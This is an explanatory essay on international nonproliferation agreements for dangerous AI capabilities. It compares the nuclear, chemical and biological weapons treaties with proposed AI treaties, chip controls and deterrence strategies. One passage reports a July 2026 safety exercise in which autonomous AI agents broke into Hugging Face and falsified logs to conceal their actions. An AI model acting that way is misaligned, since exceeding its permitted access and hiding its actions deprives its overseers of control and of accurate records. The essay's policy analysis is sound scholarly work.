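# Nonproliferation agreements for dangerous AI capabilities, and how to tell legitimate developers from criminal or reckless ones

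## What nonproliferation means, and where AI agreements stand

A nonproliferation agreement for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a pact among states, or among companies, to keep certain dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, or to stop anyone from building systems that have them. The idea comes from nuclear weapons, where a treaty has restricted who may have them since 1970. The United States and China have held official talks about the dangers of AI on and off since 2023 but have not concluded such a pact.

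The main practical difficulty is that the things an agreement would control also have good uses. A laboratory that uses an AI model to design a vaccine can look, from outside, much like one that uses the same model to make a virus spread more easily. A cluster of AI chips (thousands of processors wired together to work as one machine) can serve a hospital and also a thief who has stolen a password. A lawful company can skip its tests and release a model that helps strangers break into power stations. An agreement that treats all these people alike will either block legitimate work or allow misuse, so it has to tell them apart using evidence that an outsider can get.

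Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to those who don't have it, while disarmament means getting those who have it to give it up. Neither term quite fits an AI capability that nobody has yet. Preventing the spread of such a capability means that everyone holds off building it, including whoever is in the lead.

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends, often with the same equipment and knowledge. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and an AI model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Almost all AI is dual-use, so an agreement needs to restrict something narrower. A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, or to automate the building of more capable AI.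 Most uses of AI fall well outside this definition.

### Legitimate, criminal and reckless developers

A legitimate developer has a lawful purpose and takes adequate precautions. A company with good intentions but an unsecured server does not qualify. A criminal developer intends harm or knowingly serves others who do, however careful its precautions. A reckless developer has a lawful purpose but knowingly runs a serious and unjustified risk of harm to others.

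Criminality therefore depends on a developer's purpose and recklessness on its precautions, and evidence of one is little help in judging the other. To establish a criminal purpose, an investigator asks who placed the order, who paid, who the customers were and what the developer hid. To establish recklessness, the investigator looks for test results, staff warnings and records of how managers responded to them. A background check on a company's founder may catch a criminal but will not show whether the company tests its models before release, and a criminal who tests carefully could pass an audit of that testing.

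An incident from July 2026 shows why whether a developer is criminal and whether it is reckless are separate questions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report from the US government's international broadcaster, relays a Reuters account of nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with models from the American company OpenAI. During a safety exercise, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The exercise's purpose goes a long way toward ruling out crime, but whether the company was reckless depends on how well it had isolated the agents and what it had reason to expect of them.

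The word "knowingly" in the definition of recklessness excludes a developer that never noticed the risk, perhaps because it never looked. Lawyers would call such a developer negligent, and it still isn't legitimate, because its precautions fall short. An agreement can reasonably deny it a dangerous capability without accusing it of anything, which is a good reason to keep the test for who may hold a capability separate from the test for whom to punish.

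### The three weapons treaties

Drafters can draw on three existing treaties that try to suppress a weapon while letting peaceful users keep their materials: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

| Treaty | In force | What it forbids | Who may hold what | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1970 | New members of the nuclear club: other states may not acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised holders may not pass them on | Weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Nuclear material for peaceful use: any member | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must have access to the nuclear material of members without the bomb |
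| BWC | 1975 | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons | Weapons: nobody. Germs and toxins: anyone with a peaceful purpose, in types and amounts that fit it | No inspectorate |
| CWC | 1997 | Developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons | Weapons: nobody. Toxic chemicals: anyone with a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

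The NPT sorts states into two classes and makes promises to the second class in return, while the other two treaties apply one rule to every state. All three bind governments, so they reach a company or a graduate student only through national law. This matters a good deal for AI because companies build most of it.

How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI is disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the standard objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private organisations carry out much of the research, experts disagree about how large the risks are, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz argues that the comparison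 can still help, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. That seems right, but it does not make the nuclear case the best model. Hatz's sample could not show that it is, since every work in it had already chosen the nuclear comparison. Hatz points out that the European Union's AI Act borrows from product-safety law instead.

### Compute, weights and open weights

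Nuclear inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium because every nuclear bomb requires one or the other. Several proposals in Hatz's review identify advanced chips as a similar bottleneck for AI.

Chips supply compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training is the long and expensive stage in which a developer adjusts a model using large amounts of data until it performs well. A training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months if each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second. That many chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which an inspector can look for.

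This process produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model using far less compute than training took. Unlike stealing uranium, which reduces the owner's stock by an amount that weighing can reveal, copying weights leaves the original in place.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Scientists and small firms can then study and adapt the model without asking permission, but so can criminals, who can also train away any refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a rule about who may hold a dangerous capability will mostly be too late unless it takes effect before release.

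### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no publicly known international agreement binds states to limit what AI systems can do or who may have them. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is legally binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on capability. In the United States, leading companies signed a voluntary White House Accord in September. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a plan for an emergency line.

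The Trump administration now says "super intelligence", or "SI", where nearly everyone else says AI. Researchers, Hatz included, reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human intelligence. So an "SI incident" in a White House text may involve an ordinary AI program. When Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, wanted to ban "artificial superintelligence" in November, she presumably meant only the most extreme systems. VOA used both senses in a single article. A treaty that left the term undefined could cover every chatbot or no existing system.

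#### From Woodside to the September summit

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, where the two governments discussed an emergency channel for AI. According to four people who attended a follow-up session in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. That November, the two sides agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in Washington then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unprecedented abilities to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments enough to revive the idea of a channel.

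The channel came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In China's account, Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (summarised in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

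Neither the fact sheet nor the officials explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed suggested what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the term to cover more serious events, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, a distinction close to the one between recklessness and crime.

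According to Triolo, each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can only share what it knows about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Even then, they would use the channel only to report accidents that had already happened, and it would not restrict what anyone builds or shares.

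#### Shenzhen in November

Ahead of the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

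The chief result on AI was an oral agreement. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese state news agency's more general version, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The military part therefore rests on American accounts, and nobody has said publicly which actions count as "major". Even if both sides honoured the agreement fully, it would govern only how armed forces use AI, and would not restrict which capabilities they or anyone else could acquire.

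The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) came out of a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same day. Its four points, reproduced in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), include a promise of dialogue on preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons but do not mention AI.

APEC's 21 members also adopted a joint text, and press accounts differ on its substance. *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet City News Service, describes it as a roadmap that includes AI governance. *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the text only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion. ABC Color's account seems more accurate, because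 even the Chinese report lists digital tools for health care and retraining for workers but no limit on any AI system, and describes APEC's framework as voluntary and non-binding.

It is not publicly clear whether the dialogue held its own November round or whether the incident channel works yet. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

#### What each government says about slowing down

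Trump's position has shifted in tone more than in substance. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but acknowledged that the technology has bad elements that need watching. After the trip, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (The Epoch Times, 2026). His condition was that regulation must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". These statements can be consistent if he means light rules that Washington controls. They leave little room for an international body, and Michael Kratsios, the White House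 science adviser, ruled one out more plainly when he wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Xi sounds more worried than Trump and has been more willing to talk about common rules. In both September and November, he asked that AI remain under human control. But neither leader has publicly proposed slowing AI development. Trump claimed in September that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", but he is the only source for that claim.

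Some scholars would expect little more at this stage. In a 2025 study that Hatz discusses, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping further spread. They think a multilateral AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability means for AI. The two governments are still some way from that understanding, since they have not yet defined what counts as an incident.

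Washington also restricts China's access to the technology on its own. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced AI chips for China, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington sees this as nonproliferation, but Jake Sullivan, who ran the earlier talks as President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". Chip controls imposed the same week as a summit are unlikely to change their minds.

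## Choosing whom the agreement restrains

Drafters of an agreement must decide early whom it will restrain. Researchers have proposed three approaches. The first would bar everyone, including the United States and China, from building the most dangerous systems. The second would let states keep building if they accept common rules, and would stop sales of advanced chips to states that don't. The third, the most permissive, would leave the great powers free to compete and try only to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. All three borrow from the NPT or deliberately depart from it, so it helps to know that treaty's terms first.

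### What the NPT's members promised each other

A single date separates the NPT's two classes of member: a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The main terms, which the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reprints, are these:

- **Article I:** The nuclear-weapon states will not hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to make or acquire them.
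- **Article II:** The states without nuclear weapons will not accept, make or acquire any.
- **Article III:** Those states accept IAEA inspection safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without the bomb unless those safeguards cover the material.
- **Article IV:** Every member keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members will share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.
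- **Article VI:** Every member will negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.
- **Article X:** A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

States without the bomb therefore give up the option of building one and let inspectors in. In exchange they get help with nuclear energy, a promise that the states that have it will negotiate disarmament, and neighbours who have accepted the same limits.

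Many of them think this was a poor deal. Inspectors check that they keep their side of it, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and nobody inspects progress towards it. All five recognised holders still have their weapons more than half a century later, and New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, has expired. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became its foreign minister later that year, made the same complaint in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no state that has them has signed it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories.

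The NPT's defenders usually appeal to safety rather than fairness. They argue that a state without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either, and that a few holders are less dangerous than many. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. That doesn't prove the treaty worked, since some states would have gone without anyway because an ally protected them or because a bomb cost too much. The members' decision to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995 is better evidence, because they could have let it lapse or renewed it for a limited time when its first 25 years ran out. The United States lobbied hard for the extension, but the decision still suggests that most members preferred an unequal treaty to none.

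### Restraining everyone, the leaders included

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If so, no developer is careful enough to be exempt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore drafted a treaty with no equivalent of the five nuclear-weapon states, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Good intentions would not exempt a developer, and anyone who exceeded the treaty's limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

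The draft also goes further than Article I of the NPT, which only forbids helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Members of the MIRI agreement would have to help stop others from building superintelligence, or at least not obstruct efforts to stop them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore starts with a US-China core and aims for global membership. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body. This body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries might join the council later. Until then,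 members such as India or France would be accepting rules that only the United States and China could change, so the draft has its own hierarchy even though the limits on AI apply to everyone.

#### What members would give up

Members would ban large training runs. Medium-sized runs would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Owners would have to move their AI chips into a monitored facility if the cluster was bigger than roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Governments would also have to find chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so the old chips will still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

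The restrictions on research are harder to accept, and Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They support them here mainly because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to lower a safe training limit to a ninth of its original level after two years, and to less than a two-hundredth after five. Eventually they would have to police home computers. A single invention can also bring a larger drop than the yearly trend. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research that would undermine monitoring. It allows narrow uses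 such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until a dangerous system is in sight, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a successor, which would take far more intrusive monitoring.

Members could keep using existing AI models and run supervised chips for permitted work, and they would get some assurance that their rivals had stopped. Scher and colleagues concede serious drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. A government could also abuse the new monitoring powers. They reply that the present course might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be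 worse for freedom. That reply, like most of the case for the treaty, is convincing only if superintelligence is a realistic near-term prospect.

#### What would happen to countries that stayed out

One objection is that countries outside the agreement could keep developing the capabilities it restricts. MIRI says they could also wreck the agreement by hiring members' researchers, undercutting members' companies, or hosting secret projects on a member's behalf.

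MIRI's answer relies mainly on chips. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. If the coalition included China, the United States and its close allies, outsiders could not produce competitive chips, and those they already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. Countries that stayed out would face trade sanctions and import bans on their AI services. A rule against assisting banned research would still apply to people who moved to a country outside the agreement.

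If all this failed, members could sabotage a project that was credibly moving towards superintelligence. As a last resort, they could mount a targeted military attack, which the Executive Council would then review.

The argument about chips holds for the near term if China joins. Over a longer period, outsiders could find algorithms that need fewer chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a poorly equipped state many years. MIRI wants membership at least as wide as the NPT's, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues think it could not survive a single failure of an AI agreement, since they rate one superintelligence anywhere as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war. The agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on the threat of force.

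Scher and colleagues also accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. MIRI suggests working toward an agreement in steps. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips in its own country. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits would come last. The incident channel announced in September 2026 falls somewhere in the middle of this sequence, but neither government has publicly agreed to give notice of its training runs.

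### Chips for states that comply

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let the leaders continue the largest training runs wherever a government supervises them properly. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without such supervision.

An International AI Agency would set the standards and monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. To qualify to buy advanced chips, a state would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of the chips it has. It could then buy as many as it needed. This applies the export rule in Article III of the NPT to chips. A state that failed to qualify could fix its rules and ask to be assessed again.

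Only a handful of countries would have to join at the start, because the important steps of chip production take place in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would give up some sales but gain protection against what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. Such a country could endanger its neighbours and undercut companies that follow the rules.

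Belfield thinks chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. The sensitive nuclear goods on the main export-control list have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Chips are also hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date, so a state that broke the rules would fall behind once its supplies stopped. The agreement would also leave nearly all of the electronics trade alone, since Belfield and his co-authors have estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

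States that the agreement restrains could make the same complaint that they make about the NPT. Belfield expects it from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and he expects China to see the scheme as hostile. He replies that American export controls already shut China out, while his agreement would at least give it a way back in. That would improve on the NPT, under which a latecomer cannot become a recognised nuclear-weapon state however well it behaves. But Belfield doubts that China would be in the agency, given its rivalry with the United States and American fears of espionage. Without a say in the standards, China would have little reason to trust whoever decides whether it meets them.

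Belfield's assumption that the export controls would last has held up, and Washington tightened them again in November 2026. He also expected domestic regulation to grow, starting from President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The United States, as the main chip supplier, would now struggle to meet the standard it was supposed to enforce on its customers.

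### Keeping AI from rogue actors while great powers deter each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that great powers will restrain themselves by treaty, and think a treaty may not be necessary. They expect any state that gets close to superintelligence to frighten its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished.

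Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Data centres are difficult to defend. Building one underground takes three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. If every government understands this, none should expect to win a race to superintelligence. Governments could make the standoff safer by building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals don't attack a facility that only serves customers.

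On this view a general halt is both unnecessary and unrealistic. Armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues were criticising voluntary moratoriums, several months before Scher and colleagues published a draft that provides for inspectors and permits the use of force. The objection about verification therefore applies less to that draft, but the one about what armed forces want still holds.

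#### What great powers would do together

Deterrence is less reliable against terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them access to dangerous AI. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, send officers to check that the chips are where the buyer said, and have the chips report their location. Companies would protect model weights and add safeguards against misuse. States would also agree to ban releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

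The proposed security should protect models from terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle, but it need not stop a superpower's spies. Stopping those spies would take years and would probably drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

The main attraction of this design is that great powers would give up very little. They would track their chips and refrain from releasing the most dangerous models, but would otherwise keep competing. A good precedent is the help the United States gave Russia in securing its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, because a theft would have endangered both countries. The joint prevention of misuse that Xi mentioned in September would fit this design, and China and the United States could both sincerely commit to it.

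#### Whether the deterrence would work

The rest of the strategy is weaker because it relies entirely on sabotage, or the fear of it, to restrain great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates how likely each step is if the previous ones hold.

| Step | Main reason to believe it | Main reason to doubt it | Delaney's estimate |
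|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Even superintelligence may not be able to neutralise China's nuclear weapons | About 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | It could not trust an American promise to leave it alone afterwards | It may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up quickly | About 60% |
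| The United States backs down | Its public would much rather avoid a world war | It may think China is bluffing, or see backing down as weakness | About 60% |

Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and someone who thinks China is more determined could reasonably get a much higher figure. But Delaney thinks the mechanism will probably fail to achieve even a modest delay of six months. He also points out that there is no clear line at which sabotage becomes justified, so the leader could add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to act.

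Tracking chips and guarding weights would be worthwhile against terrorists even if no government ever sabotaged another's data centre. But if deterrence fails, the strategy has little left to restrain a reckless great power.

### Whether sharing the benefits spreads the danger

Article IV of the NPT is based on the idea that states will accept limits in exchange for peaceful technology. The MIRI draft similarly offers supervised computing, and Belfield proposes offering chips. But peaceful technology can also make it easier to break the rules.

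The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this for nuclear technology in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. In the best-known case, India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

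Fuhrmann may have the order of events wrong, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor first. The type of help may also matter more than the number of agreements. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks sensitive assistance matters most, such as help with enriching uranium or designing a weapon. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000. He suggests that such programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to spot and sanctions more painful. Both Miller and Fuhrmann could be right, since Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied foreign help, but their findings together make it hard to claim that all sharing backfires.

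For AI, Fuhrmann's finding is a bigger worry for Belfield's agreement than for the MIRI draft, because the recipient country would own its chips and would still have them after it stopped complying, at least until they became obsolete. The MIRI draft would have the country use chips in a monitored facility, where the coalition could cut off its access. Under either design, the country would keep what its engineers had learned.

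### How an agreement could end

An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member wants to leave. Finke looked at the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the NPT, the BWC, the Paris climate agreement and several arms treaties. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty, and the terms deal mostly with members that leave early. This makes sense for nuclear weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary.

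The precedents for leaving early aren't reassuring. Withdrawal clauses usually resemble the NPT's Article X, which lets the departing state judge whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any member end it for everyone by giving notice, and Japan did.

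An AI agreement that ends when it has succeeded needs a definition of success. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. The agreement could instead end after a long period without AI accidents, but a lack of accidents under strict limits reveals little about what would happen without those limits. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an accident on purpose. A consensus among experts comes closest to measuring whether AI is safe. Scher and colleagues suggest something like it: a research field with years of success at making AI safe, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to take development further. Nobody has yet turned this into a test that two governments that distrust each other could both apply.

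Finke would postpone that problem with a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for easing the limits. If members can't agree on its proposals within the five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

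The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date, and a departing state must give 12 months' notice and help ensure that it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence. If the state tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it would still face sabotage or attack. Finke's limits lapse if members can't agree to keep them, while MIRI's stay until the Executive Council agrees to change them.

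Finke's default will alarm anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, but a government that must surrender its AI chips before leaving may well decide not to join. Finke's short notice period is also based on the assumption that members can't reliably see or stop an outsider's build-up. If chip monitoring worked as well as MIRI hopes, members could safely accept a longer notice period.

Belfield's agreement needs fewer of these provisions, because a state that meets the standard regains access to chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no general treaty between the great powers, so they offer no exit clause for them. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, however.

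### Whom each design has to identify

| Design | Whom it must identify | What it can leave aside |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Anyone, anywhere, who holds a large chip cluster or does restricted research | The developer's motives |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that fall short of the standard, and buyers who would pass chips on to them | The conduct of individual developers, which national regulators would judge |
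| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorists and other rogue actors among ordinary buyers, employees and users, and rival projects close to superintelligence | Most AI work by great powers and their companies |

Designs that forbid less depend more on judging people. An inspector under the MIRI draft could count chips without asking what they were for, although deciding which research is forbidden would take more judgment. Under the *Superintelligence Strategy*, a chip seller has to work out whether a customer with ordinary paperwork is a front for someone else. The designs also differ in how they would treat a lawful company that skips its safety tests. MIRI's limits would apply to it as they would to everyone else. Belfield would leave it to a national regulator, which might be lenient towards a leading local company. The *Superintelligence Strategy* has the fewest ways to restrain it, because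 the company isn't a terrorist group and a rival government would have no reason to sabotage its project until the project looked like a threat.

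## Defining what is forbidden

After deciding whom to restrain, drafters must define what those people may not do. They can list forbidden items, forbid anything held for a harmful purpose, limit quantities, or forbid whatever a test shows to be dangerous. The choice determines what evidence officials need and how many honest people break the rule by accident.

| Where the line runs | Who can apply it | What it misses | What lawful work it catches |
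|---|---|---|---|
| Listed item | A customs officer or company clerk with a copy of the list | Anything new, secret or slightly altered | Every lawful use of a listed item |
| Purpose | A prosecutor, court or government that can find out what the holder intends | Holders who hide their purpose, and careless ones who mean no harm | Little in principle, though work on defences can look like preparation for an attack |
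| Quantity | An inspector who can measure | Small amounts that still do great harm | Large but harmless projects |
| Tested capability | Specialists with access to the finished model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Medical or defensive work that needs the same ability |

### Chemicals: a purpose test with three lists

Article II of the CWC, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons), defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. This rule, which lawyers call a general-purpose criterion, bans an item whenever someone holds it for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it appears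 on a list.

Phosgene, for example, killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and chemical companies now make it in very large amounts for polyurethane foam and hard plastics. A factory can legally hold many tonnes of it for these uses, but a militia that fills a few shells with it has made chemical weapons. The quantity is also evidence of purpose, so a university laboratory that kept tonnes of phosgene "for research" would have to explain why it needed so much.

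Inspectors can't investigate the intentions of every chemical company, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals to monitor, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* explains that chemicals are listed according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them, and that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Typical rule |
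|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Little or none | A state may have no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Companies declare amounts above a set level |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Often very large | Companies declare much larger amounts |

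The UK government's *Schedule 3 toxic chemicals* lists phosgene first. A British site that plans to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare this in advance, according to the government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may supply Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

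#### How the Novichoks stayed off the list until 2019

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but the CWC took effect in 1997 without them on any schedule. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons, explains why in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*. Governments feared that listing the agents would force them to regulate the ingredients, which could hamper the chemical industry, and might help enemies work out how to make the agents. The United States classified the agents as top secret for years. An agreement on AI could face the same difficulty, since people seeking dangerous capabilities could use a public list of dangerous training techniques as a guide.

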